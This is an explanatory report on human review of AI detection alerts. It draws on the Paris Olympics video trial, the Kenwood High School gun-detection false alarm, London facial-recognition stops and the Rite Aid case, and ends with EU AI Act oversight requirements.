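Hiding the detector's answer until the reviewer has decided may keep it from influencing the decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals shown in photographs. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people liked them less, and the benefit was greatest for those who enjoy effortful thinking. An office that introduced such a design could therefore expect complaints and uneven results.

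At a real review desk, reviewers who can't see the box or the score still know that the image was flagged, which is a hint. An office can weaken the hint by replacing the question "Is this a phone offence?" with neutral ones, such as what the driver has in each hand and whether the strap is visible from shoulder to hip. To remove the hint altogether, it would have to mix in images the detector had not flagged.

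Both measures would add to reviewers' work. If the extra question took five seconds, asking it for all of Queensland's 2.7 million flags would add 3,750 hours a year to the roughly 7,500 hours needed for first checks at ten seconds each. Mixing in one unflagged image for every flagged one would add another 11,250 hours and show contractors 2.7 million more pictures of people who are not suspected of anything. In Victoria, reviewers would have to see the unflagged images within 24 hours, because state rules require their deletion after that.

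Recording a first answer can also make people stubborn. A reviewer who has written "no phone" may defend that answer even after a box marks a phone in the driver's other hand. At a traffic office, this mostly benefits the driver. It would be a serious drawback in a control room, where missing a weapon is the worse error. An operator with only a few seconds also has no time to answer twice.

Using the two-step procedure on only a sample of flags would take much less time. If one Queensland flag in twenty went through it, the extra question would take under 200 hours a year and give the office about 135,000 pairs of answers, one from before the reviewer saw the detector's full output and one from after. The reviewers to retrain would be those who often changed "no phone" to "phone" once the box appeared but couldn't say which edge or lens they had overlooked.

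## Live video alerts at the Paris Olympics and in an American school

A control-room operator who receives a live alert may have only seconds to judge it, whereas an officer reviewing a phone offence can set a doubtful photograph aside and return to it later. The live scene keeps changing. The person on the railway line walks on, the owner of the bag returns, or the object in somebody's hand goes into a pocket. If the operator confirms a false alarm, responders go to the spot at once, and sometimes they are armed.

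Doubt is also harder to deal with. When Dutch traffic officers "throw out" a doubtful picture, the worst result is that an offender escapes a fine. Throwing out every doubtful picture of a gun would be far riskier, but sending armed police to each one would also be dangerous, so the operator needs a quick way to find out more.

Gornet and Maxwell expected their conclusion about traffic images to apply to the smart video trial planned for the Paris Olympics. The trial has since taken place.

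### What the software could flag in Paris

Some French towns and transport companies already used software to analyse security video, but the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, describes the legality of this as uncertain until a law of May 2023 authorized a trial. The law covered large sporting, recreational and cultural events and the public transport serving them. A decree listed eight things the software could look for:

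- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- overcrowding
- fire

The law banned facial recognition. It also required people to stay in control of the software at all times, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

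The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation, covers about thirty events, seventy places and 800 cameras. The users were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras but only a few dozen people to watch them.

An SNCF operator received an alert giving the type of event, the camera, the date and the time. Nothing on the screen marked what had set off the alert, so the operator had to look for it, and could open any of the 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked alerts first and called the security control post if they thought the risk might be real. The control post then decided whether to send someone.

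The rule that a person must decide had an odd effect on how one offence was recorded. After an alert, an SNCF operator saw somebody in a closed tunnel and called the railway's security staff, who wrote up the offence. Their record named the operator but did not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation explains the omission by saying that a human had made the detection. A human did make the final judgement, but readers of the record would not learn why the operator was looking at that tunnel.

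### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The share of false alarms depended heavily on the type of event. The percentages below are calculated from the committee's counts.

| Event | User and period | Alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 67% |
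| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |

Many technically correct alerts were useless. During the Olympics, SNCF's software issued 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false alarms, mostly triggered by station furniture, reflections and puddles. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment that was unattended but not a concern. SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant, or about 8%. Over the same period, RATP operators received 2,085 alerts and passed 14 to the control post, less than 1%.

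Precision is therefore a poor measure of how useful a live alert is. A maintenance worker on the tracks sets off a correct intrusion alert, but the operator still has to find out that he is allowed to be there.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The Comité d'évaluation reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. But even if every correct intrusion alert from the 56 days had come during the Olympics, the share could not have exceeded 78%. Either one of the counts is wrong or the definitions changed.

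The committee also knows little about what the software missed. It had hoped staff would test the software by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, but they hardly ever did. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no event that the software should have flagged. Users had often set the threshold for crowd movements so high that there was almost nothing to evaluate. RATP's software flagged no crowd movements during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert.

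Very few alerts led anyone to act on the ground. SNCF counted seven interventions over the whole trial, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object, and the Paris police had one. RATP describes 62 "operational interventions", but according to the committee these were cases that operators passed on for a further check, and only a few led somebody to intervene. The exceptional number of police and security staff at the Games partly explains the low figures, because they would have noticed most problems themselves. The committee calls the operational value limited but real. It was clearest at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software watched a large uninhabited area that no patrol could cover continuously, across the river from the rowing events.

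### Why a bag needs a history and an intruder may not

Calling a bag abandoned means claiming that its owner put it down and left, which a single image cannot show. The software only checked whether anyone had stood near the object during a set period, such as a minute.

The software can wrongly flag a bag as abandoned when the owner is watching it from just outside the picture, or when it fails to detect an owner sitting beside the bag in clothes the colour of the floor. It can also miss an abandoned bag if other passengers keep walking past, because it cannot tell one person from another and treats the bag as attended. In a busy station, this second error could easily hide a bag that staff need to check.

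The operator can correct the first error by going back to the moment the bag appeared, seeing who put it down, and looking for that person on neighbouring cameras. SNCF has twenty minutes after an object is found to make these enquiries. If staff find the owner, they can avoid closing off part of the station. SNCF has to do this for about 14,000 objects a year.

The law slowed this search by allowing software to find the bag but not to look for its owner by clothing or build. A European project called Prevent had developed a way to do this without using faces, but SNCF and RATP cancelled their operational tests because the new law didn't permit such searches. For an operator with twenty minutes, software that found the owner would be much more useful than a heatmap of the bag. But it would also let operators trace people who had done nothing wrong, and the Comité d'évaluation leaves lawmakers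 to decide whether the benefit justifies that.

Operators can recognize some false alarms at once, without any history. For example, the software sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. This error is still serious if it keeps happening, because it repeatedly draws security staff's attention to people who are only sitting down.

An intrusion is usually easier to judge, because a clear view of somebody on the tracks is enough reason to act, whatever that person did a minute earlier. When it is hard to judge, the camera angle is often the reason. The picture is flat, so the head and chest of a passenger standing safely near the platform edge can appear to be over the rails. Another camera beside the platform would show where the passenger is standing. SNCF's software also flagged passengers getting on and off trains, and branches, animals and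 insects caused some of the false alarms at Vaires-sur-Marne.

What happens after an intrusion can matter more than what came before. At the Gare du Nord, an alert led an operator to notice a person on the Eurostar tracks. The operator warned the station's security staff, but the national police caught the person further along. People responding to an alert need to know where the person is now, which may be out of view of the camera named in the alert.

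Reviewers need a few seconds of video from before a crowd-movement alert, because a still image of people leaving a concert looks much the same whether they are walking or running. The software sometimes flagged groups who were simply walking in the same direction. Reviewers can see overcrowding in one image, but a second image taken a minute later would show whether the crowd was getting denser.

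### An alert every thirty seconds in Cannes

At the Cannes Film Festival in May 2024, software from another company, Videtics, produced 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras in 13 days. The one municipal police officer on each shift received an alert every thirty seconds on average, day and night. The officers handled 25,639 alerts, with at most 44 seconds for each on average, and left more than 11,000 unhandled. None of the alerts they handled required anyone to go to the scene.

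SNCF, by contrast, received about 28 alerts a day from up to 300 cameras. An operator there had time to open other views and rewind the video. In Cannes, an officer who did the same for one alert would have missed several others.

The way Cannes organized the work made things worse. Only police officers could legally use the software, so the city's civilian camera operators, who knew the cameras and the streets, could not help. The officer worked at a separate computer in a separate room and had to keep a log by hand. The software was not connected to the control room's usual system. According to the Comité d'évaluation, staff found the arrangement discouraging.

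Later tests in Cannes went better. The city raised the threshold, chose lower cameras, gave officers several screens and replaced the handwritten log with an electronic one. Some set-up mistakes remained. At a marathon, the permitted direction of movement was reversed in the software, and nobody managed to correct it before the race ended. As with New York's kerb map, an operator could spot the error only by knowing the rule as well as seeing the picture.

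### What the operators asked for

RATP would have liked the screen to show what had triggered an alert, but SNCF preferred its operators to study the image without being influenced. Both preferences are reasonable, since the frames in the airport experiments sometimes helped screeners and sometimes misled them. A mark would save time when the alert is about a small bag in a crowded hall, but would add nothing when it is about somebody lying alone on a platform. A button that showed the mark on request would suit both companies.

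SNCF's operators sometimes struggled to find the cause of an alert, even with other video available. But one of them told the Comité d'évaluation that the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood why they happened. He worked with relatively few alerts and could see the puddle or the bench for himself. This supports Gornet and Maxwell's view that people can often recognize an error without an explanation of the software, if they have time to look.

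Most of the other requests were practical. Operators wanted to switch off a camera that kept sending the same false alarm, which they could do only when somebody from the interior ministry was present. The Paris police wanted a sound with each alert, so that an officer didn't have to watch the screen constantly. They also wanted fewer interfaces than the three they had to use. They had to type every alert into a spreadsheet because the software did not produce the log that the law required. RATP wanted to meet the supplier afterwards and go through the causes of the alarms.

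The committee added that an alert is useful only if somebody can get there in time. SNCF did not use the software in stations where the nearest guard was too far away. An operator deciding whether to send someone therefore needs to know who is available and how long they will take to arrive.

### The trial after March 2025

The 2023 law authorized the trial until 31 March 2025. An Assemblée nationale opinion on a later bill, about the 2030 Winter Olympics, discusses running the trial at those Games. Socialist members of the Assemblée proposed an amendment that would have limited the software to detecting abandoned luggage and fires, and only during the Games. Neither the opinion nor the amendment establishes that the trial has legally resumed.

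The choice of luggage is surprising because abandoned objects produced by far the highest share of false alarms at both transport companies. It may make more sense for protecting privacy, since a bag alert is about an object rather than a person, but the operator then has to look for the owner.

Later assessments reached broadly similar conclusions. The Sénat concluded that the trial had not allowed a real assessment of whether such software is worth using. A report from the Assemblée nationale also found it too early to judge, but considered the tool interesting and concluded that the trial should be extended. In January 2026, *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026) reported that, according to members of parliament and the evaluation committee, the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The article appeared in the magazine of the Ligue des droits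 de l'Homme, a civil-liberties group that had opposed the trial, but this statement agrees with the committee's own figures.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the film festival, its software flagged outstretched arms and people scratching their noses. At the Christmas market, it recognized soldiers' rifles but also flagged toy pistols. Officers went to the funfair after one weapon alert and found a blunt sword that somebody had won at a stall. A similar alert at an American school had much worse consequences, even though the reviewers there judged the image correctly.

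Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a gun detector called Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, describes the intended procedure. When the software detects something that looks like a firearm, trained staff in the school safety department review the alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nothing further should happen if they cancel it.

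On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. The joint statement gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three people review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station. |
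| 7:23 | The first officer arrives. |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished his snack and put the packet in his pocket when several officers drove up, pointed their guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty packet. He remembers wondering whether he was about to die, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

Allen also says he was holding the packet with both hands and one finger out. In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, a spokesman for the vendor, Omnilert, also blames the way Allen held the packet, along with its colours and the lighting. These details might help an engineer improve the detector, but the reviewers had already reached the right answer within about two minutes.

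The case supports the French argument so far as a person looked at the picture and saw that there was no gun. It also shows the limits of a still image. If Allen had just been eating, a few seconds of earlier video would probably have shown his hand going from the packet to his mouth, which would be hard to mistake for handling a pistol. By the time the police arrived, the packet was in his pocket, so officers expecting a gun couldn't see what had caused the alert and might have thought he was hiding a weapon.

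### How police came to respond to a cancelled alert

The three people who cancelled the alert were the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a "Safe Schools Facilitator" from the county police. So about seventeen minutes before the first patrol officer reached the school, at least one person in the police department knew there was no gun.

The principal, Kate Smith, knew of the alert but, as a spokesperson for the school system acknowledged, was unaware that it had been cancelled. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, administrators and other staff receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". It is not clear whether the cancellation message failed to reach Smith, she hadn't opened it, or she didn't realize what it meant. Under the county's procedure she should have contacted the central safety staff. She told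 the school's police officer instead, which is understandable for somebody who thinks there may be a gunman outside.

The warning also became more definite as it passed from one person to the next. The software flagged a possible gun in an image, but the patrol officers were told of "a suspicious person with a weapon". They were not told that the only evidence was a camera image, or that people had already reviewed it and rejected the alert. The police said afterwards that the officers had acted on the information they had, which seems to justify the officers' actions but not the way they were informed.

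An officer did have the image at the scene. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that the officer showed it to him, and that it looked like a bag of crisps. It is unclear when the officer received it. It may have arrived after the stop, too late to help. If it arrived before, it did not prevent the error, perhaps because the officers had heard that the suspect was armed and had little time to study it. In either case, they would have been better off getting the picture with the words "reviewed, no weapon".

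Julian Jones, the councilman who asked for a review and a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes really badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". At Kenwood there were at least three: the detector flagged a snack, the principal acted on an alert without knowing that it had been cancelled, and the police sent armed officers without checking with the people who had seen the image. Either the principal or the police could have stopped the response despite the detector's error.

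Baltimore County Public Schools responded with training. It will use annual exercises to remind staff which messages are for awareness only. Administrators are to contact the safety director or the director of schools directly if they are worried, and the police will remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These steps are reasonable, but they depend on people remembering a rule when they think somebody has a gun.

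A few weeks later, police searched Parkville High School, in the same county, after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Under the county's procedure, a reviewer should validate an alert before police receive it. Either a reviewer validated the alert by mistake or decided a search was safer, or the alert again reached police by another route.

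### Sending the verdict with the image

The simplest remedy would be to alert principals only after a reviewer has decided. At Kenwood, waiting would have taken about two minutes and prevented the stop. But if there really is a gun, a principal who is alerted immediately can lock the doors sooner. It may be better to send the alert immediately, marked "not yet reviewed", and then replace that message with the reviewer's decision. A separate cancellation is easy to miss on a busy phone, but a principal who reopened the original alert would see that it had been cancelled.

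The verdict should include the image and a reason that refers to what is visible. An invented example might read: "Camera 14, north entrance, 7:04. Object is a crisp packet. No weapon. Cancelled at 7:06 by the safety department." Someone at the school could then check the reason against the picture. If the principal thought the reviewers had missed something, she could call them and say what it was, instead of reporting the original alert to someone who hadn't heard their verdict.

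Reviewers also need a third option besides confirming and cancelling. RATP's operators had something close to this. When unsure, they checked in pairs, looked at neighbouring cameras and consulted the control post, which could send a station employee to look. For a possible gun, a message might say: "Dark object in right hand, not identified. Student last seen at 7:05 walking towards the car park. Checking camera 15." Police would then know where to go and that nobody had yet confirmed a weapon. They might still come armed, but they would have a reason to keep their distance and look before giving orders.

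An "uncertain" verdict needs a time limit, or busy reviewers will use it to avoid deciding. The software could show the case again after thirty seconds with the newest video, and a supervisor could take over after a minute. These times are guesses. The right ones depend on how quickly the danger could grow, so reviewers can take longer over an unattended suitcase than over a person on a railway line.

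Whoever sends the officers should have to check the current verdict first. In Baltimore County, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, so the police station had time to call the safety department. If nobody answered, the officers could continue, but they should be told that the alert was unconfirmed.

The county could test this without frightening students by sending staff a clearly labelled practice alert, cancelling it two minutes later, and asking each recipient whether the alert was still active. Counting the wrong answers would show how often staff miss a cancellation, which the annual training alone will not reveal.

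## Facial recognition alerts and the limits of judging by eye

The reviewers in Baltimore County saw within two minutes that a crisp packet was not a gun, as almost anyone would have with a clear picture. Faces are harder to judge, because a reviewer can carefully study two sharp photographs of unfamiliar faces and still be wrong about whether they show the same person. The French premise that people classify images as well as a computer does is therefore weakest for faces.

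### From a face in the crowd to an alert

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, set up cameras in busy places and compare everyone who passes with a watchlist of people they are looking for. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe the procedure. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers called a template, does the same for each photograph on the watchlist, and gives every pair a similarity score. If *x* is the passing face, *w₁* to *w_N* are the watchlist photographs and *t* is the threshold, the software raises an alert when

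$$\max_{1\le j\le N} s(x, w_j) > t$$

Since July 2024 the threshold has been 0.64. A specially trained officer compares the camera image with the stored photograph, judges whether the match is credible, and decides what to do. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen.

A score of 0.64 measures how alike the two pictures are on the software's own scale, not a 64% chance that they show the same person. As with the phone cameras, the share of alerts that are right also depends on how rare wanted people are among those walking past.

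In a candidate search, by contrast, someone submits one picture, such as a passport application photograph, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database, often eight or ten, ranked by similarity. The simplest systems return a full list even when the right person is not in the database. The first face may then be only the most similar wrong person, so the reviewer has to be willing to answer "none of these".

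### Look-alikes chosen by software

In both procedures, the reviewer sees the stored faces that most resemble the person in question. When the software is wrong, the reviewer therefore sees the non-matches that are hardest to rule out. A larger watchlist or database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

Tests of the Metropolitan Police's software by the National Physical Laboratory in 2023 show how quickly those chances add up. At a threshold of 0.60, about one innocent face in 60,000 set off a false alert with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 6,000 with 10,000 people on it. If *f* is the chance that an innocent face scores above the threshold against one stored photograph, then

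$$P(\text{false alert}) = 1-(1-f)^N \approx N f$$

Both results give an *f* of about one in 60 million, but the police's watchlists contained 15,537 people on average between September 2024 and May 2025. At the tested threshold, a list of that length would produce a false alert for about one innocent face in 3,900.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people cope with such look-alikes. They took real Australian passport applications and had commercial software find the eight most similar faces among more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

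Untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, about the same as passport staff who checked such lists as part of their daily work (48.1%). Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail for suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%.

In earlier experiments, where people rather than software had selected the non-matching faces from much smaller collections, participants made errors about 30% of the time. Some of the difference is due to ageing, because the adults' two photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing made the task harder only when the applicant was in the list. White and colleagues attribute the many errors on the other lists to how well the software finds look-alikes. This explanation fits one of their unplanned comparisons, in which participants did slightly better with non-white applicants, possibly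 because most Australian passport holders are white and the software had fewer close look-alikes for everyone else.

The passport staff had worked there for eight years on average, but their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

A street alert shows only one pair of faces, so these percentages don't carry over directly. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers is closer to what an officer does after walking up to somebody. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people in front of them with photographs on identity cards and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

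### When the screen already says "match"

An alert also shows the reviewer the software's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a judgment of "same person" or "different people", attributed to a computer or another person. The researchers assigned the two answers to each pair equally often.

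| Label shown with the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same", but did not measurably change how well they could tell the faces apart. Telling officers to concentrate harder may therefore do little good. In a similar experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), participants followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them.

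A real alert is always labelled "same", so the most relevant comparison is between 25% and 19%. The margins of error for those figures overlap slightly, so the effect is less certain than the gap between the two labels. The volunteers were also members of the public with no time limit and nothing at stake.

Later experiments suggest that conditions on the street strengthen this influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the software's answer when masks hid part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found the same for people in a hurry. An officer faces both problems when the person in an alert has a scarf over part of their face and is walking away.

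Reviewers would not necessarily do better without the software. Modern systems are often much more accurate than the average person, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that they help people notice rare mismatches but also bias them. However, reviewers have to catch the software's mistakes while seeing its answer, even though they are often worse at matching faces than the software is.

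### How officers checked alerts in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and published their results in 2019. They counted 42 alerts that they could assess. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejections were correct, officers had accepted at least 14 of 30 false alerts, or nearly half.

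The software has since improved greatly. The recent counts come from the court case and from police figures in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

| Period or trial | Scale | False alerts | Source |
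|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | One alert per 700 faces (calculated) | 2.1% of alerts, or one per 33,435 faces | Holgate and Farbey |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 453 alerts | None | Holgate and Farbey |
| 12 months to September 2025 | More than 3 million faces | 10 | Reuters |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 faces, 173 arrests | 1 | Biometric Update |
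| Railway police trial in London, reported September 2026 | More than 500,000 faces | 1 | Liang |

Counts of false alerts for 2025 differ. The court heard of 12 between 1 January and 10 October. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reported eight. The counts cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, and false alerts are rare by either count.

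False alerts on the street are much rarer than the laboratory's tests suggest. With the watchlist of about 17,000 that Reuters describes, the test results imply around 850 false alerts for 3 million faces, but the police counted ten. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024 must explain part of the gap. How the police classify alerts may matter too, because nobody can establish whether an alert was false if the person disappears before an officer checks. In a commentary on the judgment, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues object that the police rely on accuracy figures from a test environment. In this case the street figures look better than the test figures, but the gap supports their wider point that tests are a poor guide to performance on the street.

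The figures don't show that the human check has improved along with the software. Of the 12 false alerts in 2025, four led to no contact with the person, so officers approached the other eight. That is two thirds, compared with roughly half in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched. The numbers are far too small to show that officers have become worse, and the false alerts that pass a stricter threshold are probably harder to recognize as false.

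Approaching someone after an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. Under police policy, officers should generally speak to the person if their own assessment of the images and any danger supports it. Contact must not be automatic, and officers should not treat an alert alone as enough for an arrest, search or detention. The officer at the screen may therefore be deciding only whether the resemblance justifies a conversation, though for the person approached it is still a police stop.

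A low number of false alerts doesn't by itself make the cameras useful. The railway trial cost £320,000 and, according to Liang, no arrests resulted directly from facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the Metropolitan Police nevertheless plan to put cameras on street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, with officers monitoring them remotely.

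### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024 the software flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence, as he passed police cameras near London Bridge. The photograph on the watchlist showed his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers had a camera image of Thompson and a stored photograph of a man who looked very much like him. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that he was the person on the watchlist. They still questioned him and made him prove who he was, and they threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. They dropped the matter after he showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone and they considered the police computer's information about his brother.

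Looking at the image was therefore some help, because it raised doubt. Dutch traffic officers have a motto for cases of doubt, and they delete the picture. In London the doubt led to more demands on Thompson, although the police already held some of the information that helped to resolve it. If the brother's entry had included the alleged victim's name and a warning that he had a close relative who looked like him, an officer could have read it before approaching, or at least asked a better first question.

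The threshold was 0.60 when Thompson was stopped, but a higher one might not have helped, because brothers can look alike enough to pass it. Fingerprints would have been better evidence than a third look at his face, but it is a lot to ask an innocent man to hand over more biometric data to correct the software's mistake.

Thompson received a settlement for his original claim about the stop. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the newer policy the police had adopted in September 2024, and lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the case was about whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the cameras. Nobody challenged the laboratory's accuracy results, and the judges did not examine how well officers compare faces. *High Court challenge to Met Police's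 controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants were set to appeal.

### Shop staff and 900 alerts for one photograph

The officers Thompson met had been trained to doubt an alert. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, described a much worse arrangement in its 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When the software reported a match, employees followed customers around, told them to leave, searched them or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

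According to the complaint, Rite Aid put many poor-quality pictures on its watchlist, did not test the software's accuracy, and did not adequately teach employees that a match could be false. Over five days, a single watchlist photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, more shops than one person could have visited in that time. An employee who saw only one of those alerts could not have noticed the problem, but anyone who counted alerts by photograph would have seen it immediately.

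Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Better training would have helped employees with obviously wrong alerts, but not with blurred photographs, because they cannot compare features that a photograph doesn't show.

### What to put beside the two faces

A warning about image quality would have been the most useful addition at Rite Aid. It should cover both pictures and give the reason, such as "stored photograph blurred" or "camera image taken from above", so that the reviewer knows which differences to discount and when the pictures are too poor to compare. London's police avoid part of the problem by building their watchlist mainly from custody photographs and excluding stills from security cameras, which they consider too inaccurate.

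The date of the stored photograph is less helpful. Knowing it can stop a reviewer from rejecting a correct match because of grey hair or a fuller face. But it can also lead the reviewer to dismiss a real difference between two people as the effect of, say, ten years of ageing. A reviewer who knows the date should count an unchanged scar or ear shape as evidence for a match, and give a changed hairline very little weight either way.

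Error rates are harder to use well. They have to apply to the threshold and watchlist size in use, because both change the number of false alerts. They should also cover different groups of people. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at a threshold of 0.60, but Oswald and colleagues note that racial bias appeared at lower thresholds. The officer who authorizes the cameras needs all of this information. An officer at the screen who hears only that 98% of alerts are right may look less carefully at the next one, so it would be better to show that officer some of the false alerts.

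Evidence that training people to compare facial features improves their accuracy is mixed. White and colleagues report that researchers have found some recommended methods ineffective. Feedback on right and wrong answers seems to help, as does comparing faces in a group. The seven examiners may have learned their skill, or they may have stayed in the job because they were already good at it. Their advantage tends to be greatest with good images and more time, and a street alert may provide neither. Since individuals differ so much, a police force could gain more than it would from training by testing its officers on pairs of look-alikes and assigning those who do best to review alerts.

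A second reviewer would also help, and European Union law requires one for some uses. That reviewer should judge the pair before learning the first one's answer, because Howard and colleagues found that a label from a human influenced people as much as one from a computer. Even two independent reviewers may both accept a pair of brothers as a match, for the same reason that two Dutch officers may both accept a hand at the ear.

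Corroborating evidence from outside the face doesn't have this weakness. The watchlist entry could give the wanted person's height, tattoos and known relatives, and state whether he is already in custody. It should also give the reason for the listing. During a deployment Reuters watched, officers questioned a man after an alert and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court restrictions rather than a warrant. Even when such a match is correct, the officer still has to find out what the restrictions are and whether the man has broken them.

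### A heatmap of matching features

A heatmap for a face match could mark the parts of the two pictures that contribute most to the similarity score. Suppose the score for Thompson and his brother was 0.66 (an invented figure), and covering the eyes and nose reduced it to 0.45. The heatmap would correctly be red around the eyes and nose, because the brothers presumably do look alike there. But the officer could already see the resemblance and needed to know whether it was close enough to mean that this was the same man, which the heatmap could not show.

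A map of matching features might also do harm. In White and colleagues' experiment, the examiners overlooked the right face as often as everyone else but chose a wrong one much less often, which suggests that they were better at noticing differences. The map draws the reviewer's attention to similarities instead, and it repeats the software's answer just as the label "same person" did.

A heatmap could occasionally expose a bad match, such as one where most of the score came from glasses or a shadow, but a short image-quality warning could do the same. A map of differences would be more interesting, but the software would have to separate lasting differences, such as the shape of an ear, from those due to lighting, expression and age. In the meantime, the screen could prompt the officer to look for one feature that doesn't match before deciding to approach. Finding out whether that reduces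 wrongful stops would require a trial with look-alikes, including brothers.

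## What European Union law requires a reviewer to understand

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to understand and do. That category includes facial recognition against a watchlist, but almost certainly not cameras that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seat belts. The rules for people reviewing those cameras' images therefore come mainly from data protection law and the rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

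### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The Act divides responsibility between the provider (usually the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a police force). The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below suggests how a police force could put each one into practice, in more detail than the Act gives.

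| What the overseer must be able to do | What a reviewer of facial recognition alerts could have |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Training on its usual mistakes, and a warning when one watchlist photograph causes unusually many alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Test alerts with known answers, followed by the reviewer's own results |
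| Interpret the output correctly | A note that 0.64 is a similarity score and does not mean a 64% chance of a match |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A "reject" button that is as easy to use as "confirm" and needs no manager's approval |
| Interrupt the system safely | A way to suspend a camera or a watchlist entry that keeps causing false alerts |

The clause on interpretation gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account, so a provider could comply without supplying a heatmap for every alert. In this respect, Article 14 is compatible with Gornet and Maxwell's view that reviewers rarely need to know why the software flagged a particular image.

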